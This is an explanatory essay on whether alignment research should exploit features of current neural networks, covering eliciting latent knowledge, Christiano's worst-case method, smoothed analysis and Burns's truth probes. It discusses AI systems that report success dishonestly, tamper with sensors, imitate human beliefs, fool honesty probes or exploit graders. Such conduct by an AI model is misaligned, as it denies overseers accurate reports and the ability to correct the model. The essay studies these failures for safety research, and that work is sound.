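# Whether discarding architecture-specific structure makes alignment problems needlessly hard

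## What an alignment problem statement assumes about the system

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with the intentions and values of the people who build and use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. Researchers disagree about how much a statement of the alignment problem should assume about the system. Some ask for a solution that works for any capable system, whatever its design. Others object that this discards *structure*, meaning any regularity of real AI systems that a method can exploit, from the general way developers train them to behavior typical of one model family.

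Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair faulty software, and the system reports that the repair works. The company wants to know whether the report is honest, meaning that it agrees with what the system has itself worked out about the repair. A system that overlooks a bug and reports success is honest but mistaken, while a system whose internal calculations register the bug is dishonest if it reports success anyway. Testing the software will show whether the report was accurate, but not whether it was honest.

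### One question, two systems

In its most general form, the question is whether an arbitrary program's answer agrees with what the program computed along the way. A researcher can run the program on chosen inputs and perhaps read its code, but has little else to go on. The code is of limited help because Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, rules out any procedure that could decide correctly, for every possible program, whether all of its answers will be true. A program may also hold millions of intermediate values, and the general statement gives no rule for deciding which of them amount to "knowing" that the repair failed. A program that consists of one enormous table of stored answers may have no such values.

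Neither difficulty makes the general problem hopeless. A researcher could look for a way to build systems whose reports are honest, and would not have to judge every possible program. But the method could not depend on any particular fact about how the system stores information or where its abilities came from.

The second version concerns a much narrower object, and stating it requires a few terms. A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers usually start from random values, measure the network's error on examples with a formula called the loss, and adjust the weights by *gradient descent*. In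 this procedure, they calculate how the loss would change with a small change in each weight (the gradient), subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and repeat.

A *transformer* is a neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input most relevant to the part it is processing, such as the earlier words that fix the meaning of a later one. Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. *Reinforcement learning* usually follows. Developers reward the model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones, using human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that comes before the answer.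 A *paradigm* is the combination of architecture, training data and training method that developers use to build the leading systems at a given time.

The honesty question looks quite different for a transformer pretrained on text that reasons in writing. A researcher can ask the model what it thinks. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the research group EleutherAI describes some variation on this as the most common way to find out what information a model holds. Asking only makes sense for a system that handles language, and it is of limited use when the model's honesty is in doubt. The researcher can also read the chain of thought, and may find a line where the model writes that a test still fails or that it will delete the test.

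The model produces its text from internal activations. A researcher can fit a *linear probe* to these activations, which is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The researcher chooses the numbers so that the probe separates true from false statements in cases that people can check, then applies it to the claim about the repair. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim of this work as finding patterns in the activations that robustly point to the truth, including when the model's overt output is false.

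A model that has learned during pretraining to predict human writing about software probably has internal counterparts to ideas like "bug" and "passes the test", which gives some reason to hope that a probe can find them. An arbitrary program need not have such counterparts. Developers can also alter the pretraining itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to an existing pretraining mix, which required no new algorithm or architecture. The study found that this improved what it calls alignment priors, roughly the leanings that a model brings to its later training, and appeared to reduce general capability only slightly.

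None of these tools is conclusive by itself. The chain of thought may omit the decisive step, and a probe may detect what people would believe about the repair instead of what the model computed. Still, the tools give the researcher several places to look, while the general version of the problem gives hardly any.

### From any computation to legible reasoning

Several versions lie between these two. In the table below, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more. This ordering is for explanation only and is not a standard classification from the literature.

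| The system is... | What a method can now use | How a result that uses it can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| any computation | Its responses to chosen inputs; its code, where access allows | No change of design affects it |
| any system trained by gradient descent | Gradients; a loss that the developer chooses; extra outputs and penalties added in training | Leading systems gain important abilities by some other process |
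| any transformer | A known layout of layers and attention, shared across models | Another architecture takes over |
| a transformer pretrained on human text | Internal concepts that probably overlap with human ones; a body of text that developers can edit | Training comes to rest mainly on data and rewards with little human writing in them |
| one that also reasons in legible text | Steps that a person or another model can read | Reasoning moves into the activations (*latent reasoning*), or the text stops matching the computation |

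A method that uses every row of the table works only while all four assumptions hold. If, for illustration, each has a 90% chance of holding at some future date given that those above it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The true figures could be much higher or lower. But adding an assumption can never raise the probability that the whole set holds, so each step down the table adds some risk that the method will stop working, in return for more structure to exploit.

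Some failed assumptions are also easier to notice than others. If developers replace the transformer, a tool built around its layout will visibly fail to fit the new system, and someone will have to rebuild it. But if a model's written reasoning stops matching its computation, the text can still read like good reasoning, and a check that relies on it may keep returning reassuring results.

The table simplifies in one respect, because few methods need every row above the one they mainly rely on. Reading a chain of thought, for example, depends on legible text and hardly at all on attention, so it could continue much as before if a different architecture also reasoned in plain English. For any particular result, the assumptions it actually uses matter more than its row in the table.

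### Three separate choices

Choosing a row fixes how general a problem statement is. Debates about alignment often confuse this choice with two others, how much access a researcher has to the system and how demanding a standard the solution must meet. Stating a claim of success in full separates the three. Let *C* be a class of systems and *I* the information that a method receives about each one. The claim is that, given *I*, the method works for every system in *C*, or for most of them. Generality is the breadth of *C*, access is the content of *I*, and the standard is the choice between "every" and "most".

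A statement is general if *C* includes designs that nobody has built yet, and paradigm-specific if *C* contains only systems of the current kind. There are many degrees in between.

The usual terms for a researcher's access to a model come from software testing. With *black-box access*, the researcher can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. With *white-box access*, the researcher can also read and change the weights and internal values and compute gradients through the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places grey-box access between the two, for example when an auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. It also distinguishes outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed the system, such as documentation and training data. According to the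 paper, test sets and hand-written attacks require only queries, but an auditor who wants to study internal mechanisms or train the model further needs white-box access, or an arrangement that permits the same operations without letting the auditor copy the weights.

Under the *worst-case formulation*, the strictest of the common standards, a method solves the problem only if nobody can tell a plausible story in which it fails. Paul Christiano adopts this standard in *My research methodology* for training methods meant to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A reader commenting on the essay described two weaker standards. Researchers using the naive standard accept a scheme once they can tell a story about how it works. Those using the typical-case standard look hard for ways it could fail and accept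 it if failure does not seem the most likely outcome. The commenter also asked how the worst-case standard differs from an even stricter one that rules out every logically and physically possible failure. Christiano answered that "plausible" covers a spectrum and that he saw no need to draw the line firmly.

The software repair shows that the three choices can vary independently. Take a researcher who reads the model's chain of thought and is satisfied if this exposes most dishonest reports. The check is typical-case and paradigm-specific. It is also black-box, since the chain of thought is text that the model puts out (provided that the developer lets the researcher see it). Each of these can change while the other two stay as they are:

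- The researcher keeps reading the text but now requires that no plausible way of disguising a dishonest report would get past the check. Only the standard has changed, from typical case to worst case.
- The researcher replaces the reading with a linear probe on the activations and still accepts a good success rate on current models. Only the access has changed.
- The researcher gives up the chain of thought, puts the same question to the system in many different wordings and looks for contradictions. This would work on anything that answers questions, however its makers built it, so only the generality has changed.

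Black-box access and generality are especially easy to confuse because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out in its discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, black-box audits are agnostic to a system's inner workings, which they never examine. That holds for an audit that treats outputs purely as behaviour. A check on written reasoning needs no more access than such an audit, but it depends on one of the most specific features in the table. White-box methods can also be quite general. For example, a developer could penalise the amount of computation a network performs in many designs besides transformers.

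Published proposals also mix the choices. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows. They want a method that works whatever the model has learned, which is a worst-case standard, but they consider only models trained by gradient descent, so the problem is not fully general. Some of the strategies they examine also penalise a model for features of its parameters and internal computation, because behaviour alone seems insufficient to identify an honest model.

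The worst-case standard does affect how general a claim must be in one respect, which depends on what counts as a "plausible" story. If it is plausible that developers will abandon transformers, a worst-case claim about AI as such has to cover whatever replaces them. Christiano counts this as one of the attractions of the approach, since algorithms that survive a very wide range of imagined failures have a good chance of working even if nobody can say what AI will look like. The link is looser for a claim that fixes its class of systems in advance. A researcher can still demand that a method work for every transformer pretrained on human text, even though that class is narrow.

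### Three positions

Some researchers think a problem statement should assume as little as possible about how the system is built, so that a solution covers any capable AI. Others think such statements make alignment needlessly hard, because real systems have readable internals, are trained on human text and often have a legible chain of thought. A third position, held mostly by people who favour general statements, is that results that rely on these features will stop applying once developers build AI differently.

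Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much access to the weights adds to what a researcher can learn from behaviour, whether the regularities found inside transformers are reliable and recur in other models, how far the influence of human text survives later training, and how long the chain of thought will remain readable and keep matching the computation behind it. A more theoretical question is whether a method can assume almost nothing about design and still exploit the particular structure of each network it is applied to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote their report, hopes to do this by estimating a network's behaviour from its weights. Researchers also differ in their judgement of how to bet their limited time on the features that will last.

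## The case for assuming nothing about how the system is built

Most techniques that might stop an AI from strategically deceiving people depend on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise to new situations and how both change as the networks get larger. Paul Christiano argued in his 2021 essay *My research methodology* that it should be possible to avoid such deception however those facts turn out, and he looked for training methods that would do so. The methods also had to cost little more than ordinary training and work about as well, because developers would otherwise have a strong incentive not to use them.

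Christiano's belief that such methods exist is largely intuitive. He compared the danger to a malicious file that, once unzipped, makes a computer log every keystroke and send the log to a remote server. He thought good programmers should be able to prevent that, whatever is true about compression. One reader objected that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch code that avoids it. Christiano agreed that it was in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but still saw it as the result of an avoidable design mistake.

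### Why a higher bar might be easier to work with

Christiano accepted that the worst-case standard might be impossible to meet, but gave three reasons why research under it could be easier. First, it is often quicker to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how the algorithm behaves in practice, so researchers can go through many ideas on paper. Second, they can spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, since a valid method has to work in those too. Third, a method built to this standard may well work on AI nobody can yet describe. Christiano and colleagues think this matters because a strategy that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another.

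A reader of the essay thought only the third reason made anything simpler. The reader argued that declaring a method safe requires covering every plausible story, which seems to require understanding how the method behaves. The reader also objected that solutions to toy problems often fail on practical ones. Christiano replied that researchers were still far from an algorithm that works in all the toy cases, so they could expect to iterate quickly for some time.

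Another reader described the search in logical terms, as an attempt to establish that there exists a method *m* such that, for all plausible worlds *w*, *m* is safe in *w*. The researcher keeps a finite list of worlds in which earlier methods failed, finds a method that is safe in all of them, and looks for a new world in which it fails. If there is one, the researcher adds it to the list and starts again. Each step is much easier than establishing the whole claim, and one world is enough to reject a method. But the procedure ends when nobody can find another bad world, which could mean either that the method is sound or that the researchers have run out of ideas.

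Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that reaches this point at 25–50%. He based the estimate partly on theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he thinks researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why nobody can. He would count the second outcome as a kind of success, since it would identify simple situations in which misalignment looks unavoidable. He also saw a precedent in cryptography, which began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. Wei Dai, another reader, said the analogy had made him much more pessimistic about alignment.

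Although the essay's method is theoretical, Christiano wanted empirical research to proceed alongside it. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered.

### The SmartVault

The 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) applies this approach to a single problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room). The owner can watch through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them.

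The AI is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that would follow. People rate how good some of these predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

The search may find actions that only make the video look good, such as letting a thief cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. Adding cameras could help, but the authors did not want to depend on always having enough sensors to protect the diamond from the AI itself.

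The predictor's internal calculations are another source of information. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because of the screen, those calculations must somehow reflect the screen. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposes adding a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they cannot follow.

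### Two reporters that fit the same data

To find out whether this could fail, the authors need some account of how the predictor works inside. For their main test case, they suppose that it uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the proposed actions as given and calculates the probability of each combination of values for the other variables. The authors also suppose that the people who label the training data reason with a different Bayes net.

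Suppose people think there is a 99% chance that the diamond is safe, a 0.1% chance of a theft hidden by perfect tampering, and a 0.9% chance of a theft that would show on camera. If they then see a normal-looking video, they can rule out the third possibility, so they should believe the diamond is safe with probability 0.99/0.991, or about 99.9%. But the predictor may have calculated from the details of the actions that the diamond is almost certainly gone.

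A reporter could deal with this difference in two ways. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. In the example above, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, and the simulator would report that it is safe.

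Training does not reliably favour the translator over the simulator. The translator answers questions from the predictor's internal state, while the simulator answers them from the video and the actions. People can tell what happened in every training example, so if they label the examples correctly, both models give the correct answers and have the same loss. Which one training produces then depends on whatever else influences it. If people label some examples incorrectly, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes while the translator is penalised for answering those examples correctly.

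### The builder and the breaker

The rest of the research takes the form of a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder can then contest the breaker's story. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

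In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Someone who has tampered with the camera knows it, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer will give wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts and checks for every trick a person could have thought of. That reporter matches the operator's labels and fails only when the AI uses something no person understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory.

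In another round, the builder penalises complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while the translator only has to look things up in the predictor. But the simulator's complexity is a fixed amount, *c*, that depends only on people. The translator's complexity may grow with the size of the predictor, especially if the predictor represents the room as atoms and the translator has to work out which of them make up the diamond. Once the translator's complexity exceeds *c*, the penalty favours the simulator.

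Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with an employer who suspects a translator of Chinese of making things up. The employer could secretly substitute a recording in Japanese and see whether the translations continue. The breaker answers with a reporter that has memorised what its own predictor looks like. It outputs nonsense whenever it detects a substitute and otherwise simulates a human as before.

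### Where knowledge of real networks drops out

The breaker decides how the predictor works. The builder may contest this story by showing that it contradicts itself, or that training would produce the honest reporter even in the situation described. The decisive restriction is that the builder may not object that real networks hardly ever work like that. Christiano and colleagues explicitly require a strategy to work even for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, because such a predictor, however unlikely, is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

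The game does allow some knowledge of real training. The formal problem statement starts from an arbitrary architecture, a loss and an optimisation algorithm, and asks for a modified version that answers questions using similar resources. The authors also ignore reporters that answer correctly except in 2022, when they say "banana", because they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needlessly odd solutions to deal with them. Most of the facts that the game excludes are about how a trained network represents the world.

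A proposal from a contest that the Alignment Research Center held in early 2022 shows how assuming nothing about a system's architecture makes the problem harder. The proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might raise the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator would describe the last two thefts in almost the same way, while the simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would treat a slight change in the predictor's activations as a slight change in the world. *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence slightly but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest translator's answers would also change abruptly.

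Other entrants proposed that the reporter should see only a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations for each question. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language and stores each one wherever there happens to be room. In both cases, the proposal relies on a regularity that a real network might well have, and it fails because a predictor need not have it. (The continuity proposal also has other difficulties. A small change in a ball's momentum, for instance, can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later.)

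### Are the imagined models too unrealistic?

Christiano expected many people to object at this point. His failure stories involve networks that simulate physics in detail or make deductions from a list of axioms, and he agreed that no network would learn exactly that in practice. Astral Codex Ten warned readers that many of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) objections to proposed strategies would seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre. ARC did not claim the failures were likely. Its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes them as situations that "may or may not come up in practice".

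Christiano first replied that capable networks will probably do many things that resemble the toy cases, such as drawing logical conclusions and modelling physics at some level of abstraction. A method that fails on one of these alone is unlikely to work when a network combines it with others. He had not seen any alignment scheme that works *because* a network is complex. He added that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part.

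This is a good answer to the complaint that real networks are more complicated. Although the Bayes net is simple in form, the breaker can make it as large as necessary and its variables as foreign to human thinking as necessary. The answer is weaker against the claim that real networks have helpful regularities that the toy cases lack. A real network could be far messier than the Bayes net and still have a compact internal counterpart to "the diamond is in the room". Likewise, a penalty on abrupt changes could fail on a predictor made of sentences but work on a real network because its activations vary smoothly with the world. Failure in a toy case therefore counts against a method only to the extent that real networks share the property that caused the failure.

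How much the difference between some parts and every part matters also depends on the task. Someone certifying that a network contains no deceptive reasoning has to worry about all of it, while someone checking whether the diamond is gone may need only one reliable sign. The ELK report applies this idea in its practical advice, which is to train a variety of reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. Still, the researcher has to distinguish a sign that the diamond is gone from a sign that people will think it is gone, and messiness doesn't make that easier.

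The second reply concerns training directly. Christiano and colleagues thought the messiness of a realistic AI would more likely make an honest reporter harder to train than easier. But they conceded in a footnote that it might change *when* problems occur. In what they called a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets with fewer than 10⁹ parameters might keep working for a realistic AI until it had 10¹², since most of those parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. The method would still fail a worst-case standard, because it eventually stops working. But for a developer who needs a method that works on the next few generations of AI, that thousandfold difference in size could matter more than anything else in the argument.

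Realistic assumptions about the model can also help the breaker. A model pretrained on human text has had a lot of practice predicting what people would say, which is most of what a human simulator needs, so the simulator may be easier to learn in a real language model than in the toy case. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises a related concern that if language models' internal workings become harder to understand as the models surpass human abilities, it will be increasingly unclear whether they are using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

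On balance, the replies justify using toy cases to discover how a method might fail, but they don't show that a method must pass every one to be worth using.

### Which assumptions Christiano lets in

The formulation allows facts about the world to rule out a failure story. One of Christiano's stories involved an AI that predicts its data by simulating everything down to the atoms. He noticed that this was inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. That ruled out the original story, but not a version with a less detailed, still alien model of the world.

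When every known algorithm seems doomed, he is also willing to add an assumption that makes alignment possible and to discard the stories that violate it. His example is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, roughly that an AI can gather influence on people's behalf, keep them safe, and let them decide later how to use that influence. He also expected most schemes to depend on facts that researchers would have to measure, such as whether models can perform some task easily enough. He thought such claims unusually easy to check, because later models can probably do the tasks that models could do in 2021.

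That last example suggests that it is safer to assume models can do something than to assume their internals will stay simple or familiar, because only assumptions about capability tend to become safer as models improve. Christiano's approach can use assumptions about capability, and avoiding those about internals is easier to defend than refusing to use any facts at all.

It is less clear how well established a fact must be. One reader complained that alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions, and suggested accepting some that are only very likely to hold, with support from simulations and experiments. Another, summarising the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, said he could not apply the method himself. He could always tell a story in which the AI did something unsafe in a situation its designers had overlooked, and he did not see how Christiano's stories differed.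 Christiano answered that he keeps adding detail until a story either stops being believable or seems plausible enough, and agreed that this takes discretion. Two researchers could therefore follow the same procedure and disagree about whether to assume, say, that language models contain human-like concepts.

### What followed the 2021 report

Christiano and colleagues expected that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to either solving the problem or understanding what makes it difficult. Christiano himself was more cautious, giving perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture.

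The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The prizewinning proposals got past the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC then described a new counterexample to each family of winning ideas. Several entries contained tricks or perspectives new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

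This produced no worst-case solution. That result is compatible with Christiano's forecast, but it is little evidence about whether the formulation is needlessly hard. So many people arriving at the same few ideas could mean that the problem is deep, or that the rules exclude the facts that would make progress possible. Collin Burns, for one, went on to approach latent knowledge through features of actual language models. The counterexamples also did not prove that a solution is impossible. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" had already said in 2021 that it was no longer clear whether there was any fundamental difficulty, as opposed to a series of technical ones.

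The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own work moved to the more basic question of what counts as a reason for a network's behaviour. In 2021, ARC's researchers were most excited by an approach they admitted was vague, which was to examine *why* a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. The translator's answers fit together because the predictor's internal structure reflects how the world works, while the simulator's fit together because it searches for a story that matches the video. To use this difference in training, researchers would need a precise account of such reasons. ARC later released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them, and described the formalisation as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. This was some progress towards understanding why the problem is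 hard, but it fell well short of the clear picture the researchers had hoped for.

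## The case that general statements make the problem harder than it is

Someone who thinks general statements make alignment needlessly hard can accept every counterexample that ARC gave to the contest proposals. The objection concerns what those counterexamples are evidence for, and it has three premises:

1. A general statement covers systems that no real training process would produce.
2. A method fails the general statement if it fails on even one system that the statement covers.
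3. The unrealistic systems may be the ones that cause most of the failures.

If a general statement of an alignment problem covers systems that no one will build, a method could fail to solve the general problem and still work on every real system. Its failure would then be only weak evidence that it won't work in practice.

This reasoning is sound, but whether unrealistic systems cause most of the failures is an empirical question, and the answer can vary by counterexample. ARC's Bayes net looks nothing like a trained transformer. The predictor that describes the world in sentences looked just as artificial in 2022, but models that write out a chain of thought now do part of their reasoning in sentences.

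### The precedent of the simplex method

In a famous case from the theory of algorithms, worst-case analysis gave a misleading picture of practice. A *linear program* is the problem of choosing values for some variables to maximise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. A factory might use one to decide how much of each product to make from limited materials. The permitted values form a solid with flat sides, and if a best point exists, at least one is at a corner. The *simplex method* starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

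In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. In a version with two variables, the goal is to maximise *y*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1 and *y* lies between *x*/4 and 1 − *x*/4. The corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). One edge leads straight from (0, 0) to the best corner, (0, 1), but a method that picks the other edge visits all four corners, increasing *y* at each step. With *d* variables, the same construction gives a distorted cube with 2^*d* corners, and some rules for choosing edges take the method through every one. For 50 variables, that is more than 10¹⁵ steps.

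Theorists first tried to explain the gap by studying random linear programs, on which the method is fast on average. But random programs have a very different structure from those that people solve. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a compromise, *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary chooses the program and random noise then changes it slightly. If *A* and *b* hold the numbers that define the constraints, and *T* is the number of steps, the smoothed cost is

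max over (*A*, *b*) of E[*T*(*A* + *G*, *b* + *g*)],

where the entries of *G* and *g* are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and E is the average over those draws. (The adversary's numbers have a fixed scale, so that σ measures the relative size of the noise.) Spielman and Teng proved that, for a particular version of the simplex method, this cost is at most polynomial in the number of variables *d*, the number of constraints *n*, and 1/σ. The best bound that Bach and colleagues report is of order σ^(−1/2) *d*^(11/4) (log *n*)^(7/4), so making the noise a hundred times smaller makes the bound only ten times larger.

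The bad programs therefore exist, but they are isolated. By analogy, an alignment method could fail on a few carefully constructed networks and succeed on almost all the networks near them.

### How far the analogy goes

The noise in smoothed analysis defines a probability distribution, so researchers can show that bad programs are rare. Nobody has a comparable distribution over the networks that future training will produce, so the claim that no realistic network is like that is an unproven judgement.

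The order of events matters even more. In smoothed analysis, the adversary chooses first and cannot respond to the noise, whereas an optimizing process can keep searching afterwards. Suppose a detector of dishonest reports misses one random case in a million. A researcher who tests it on a thousand random cases will almost certainly find nothing wrong. But a process that tries ten million independent cases and keeps whichever scores best has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses. Gradients can make the search far quicker. Random noise seldom changes the answer of an ordinary image classifier, but an equally small change computed from the classifier's gradients often does.

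The two kinds of failure also have different consequences. A user can see when a linear program is running too long and stop it, but a missed lie looks the same as an honest report.

Even for the simplex method, Bach and colleagues consider smoothed analysis an incomplete explanation. In real linear programs, less than 1% of the entries are non-zero, and the known worst cases are sparse too. The noise that smoothed analysis adds makes every entry non-zero. The theory also gives better guarantees when there is more noise, but real software performs worse when data is imprecise. In some practical problems, changing the constraints by one part in ten thousand can greatly alter which solutions they permit, so the numbers must be more accurate than the noise would allow.

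Their alternative begins with how the method is used in practice. They read textbooks, source code and manuals, and interviewed developers of seven software packages. They found, for example, that solvers commonly accept constraint violations of around 10⁻⁶. From such facts they derived a polynomial bound, though for a version of the method that still differs from common implementations. They insist on settling the assumptions before looking for a proof, since theorists could otherwise choose whatever assumptions make the mathematics work and justify them later.

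Alignment researchers who want to exploit structure could follow the same order, but they would have much less to observe. Programmers have run the simplex method for decades on the kinds of problem it has to solve, while nobody has yet run an alignment method on a system far more capable than people.

The precedent also partly supports the other side. Klee and Minty's examples are hard for the simplex method, but they don't show that linear programming itself is hard, and researchers later found other algorithms that take polynomial time even in the worst case. Linear programming software still includes the simplex method. In this field, then, the worst-case standard was a poor guide to whether an existing method was useful, but other methods could meet it.

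### Burns's case for using what deep learning provides

In 2022 Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worried that much theoretical alignment work was either ungrounded or intractable, because it was hard to verify, made assumptions that were not obviously true, and was in some ways too concerned with the worst case. He argued that actual deep learning systems are not worst-case systems, and that they generalise remarkably well in many ways, even where theory gives no reason to expect it.

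Burns wanted to recover the knowledge in a language model, as in ARC's problem, but from a "non-worst-case" perspective. He expected incidental properties of deep learning to be very helpful and possibly necessary. By these he meant regularities that training tends to produce although no theory guarantees them. Networks tend to represent whatever helps them predict, and representing truth should help a model predict text because true sentences tend to occur near other true sentences. Networks also often represent such features simply, for instance as a direction in the space of activations. Unlike most other features, truth is logically consistent, so if a statement is true, its negation is false. Burns and his co-authors used these ideas to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, without human labels.

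He also criticised empirical research, since a method that depends on human feedback may work today only because people can still judge most of what models produce. He therefore preferred methods that need no human judgement, because their success on human-level questions might be evidence about harder ones. He acknowledged that this evidence could mislead, since current models might represent only what a person would call true, while a superhuman model might also represent its own conclusions. He also excluded models that actively try to hide what they represent.

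This position is more careful than a general dislike of worst cases, because Burns tried to identify which features of current models superhuman models would still have. One commenter replied that what mattered was how simply a model represents truth, and that supervised methods would also work if the representation were simple enough. The commenter still thought that honest answers would more likely than not be simpler to extract than deceptive ones, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave his own version of the hypothesis a probability of about 75–80%, counting cases where developers could easily modify a model to make it true.

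These estimates are fairly close. Two people can agree that a regularity will probably hold and still disagree about whether to build on it or to work on the cases where it fails. The commenter found it hard to imagine all of Burns's approaches failing, and described focusing on such failures as a subtle methodological decision.

### Can such a method withstand optimization?

Another reader regretted the reliance on incidental properties because it probably meant the solution would not be robust enough to optimize against. Developers might train a model directly on the outputs of the method that extracts its knowledge, which the reader considered quite important. The AI might also manipulate its own internal states to fool the method, which seemed less important, depending on how fragile the method was. The reader accepted that a fragile method could still be a useful test of other techniques,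 provided nobody applied too many *bits* of optimization to it. Choosing the best of 1,024 options applies ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Burns agreed that his proposal, as stated, would not hold up if it were optimized against, but he gave two main reasons for not being very concerned. First, he thought that recovering knowledge without that pressure was a natural smaller problem that contained much of the difficulty and would teach researchers a lot. Second, solving it might provide something like an aligned superintelligent oracle, which would answer questions honestly and help people find more robust solutions. He also had ideas for extending the method to deal with optimization, but his argument did not depend on them.

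This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it limits how people can use the result. Someone who asks the oracle to rate a million plans and carries out the highest-rated one has applied about 20 bits of optimization to its answers. Developers who discard every model that fails an honesty check, and train new ones until one passes, also apply some optimization pressure, even if they never train on the check. With 20 candidates, they apply at most about four bits, far less than gradient descent can apply over a long training run.

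FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, draws a similar distinction in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which considers a main system and a helper model with exploitable flaws. The main system is more likely to exploit those flaws if it gets its training signal from the helper, or if it has situational awareness, the ability to recognise and reason about its own circumstances. It is less likely to do so if it is trained towards a goal largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper is an interpretability tool that only inspects the system. The risk also depends on the main system's abilities and computing resources. A method like Burns's therefore looks safest as a separate check on systems of limited ability, and the case for it weakens as systems learn more about how people check them.

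### Turner's objection to robust graders

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a common strategy for aligning AI creates unnecessary difficulty. Developers using this strategy write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and try to make the AI care only about that objective. The objective then has to be a *robust grader*, which means it must give the right score to every plan a very capable agent might consider, including plans designed to earn an undeserved score.

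Turner gives the example of an AI meant to make diamonds. An AI that cares about how many diamonds a grader *expects* from a plan doesn't care about diamonds, and it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner was 95% confident that any such grader would have inputs that an agent could exploit, because there are exponentially many possible plans, the agent is superintelligent, and real-world tasks have no crisp definition. In a comment on his related essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he said that this design forces people to solve "ridiculously hard subproblems" that would not arise if the AI valued diamonds directly.

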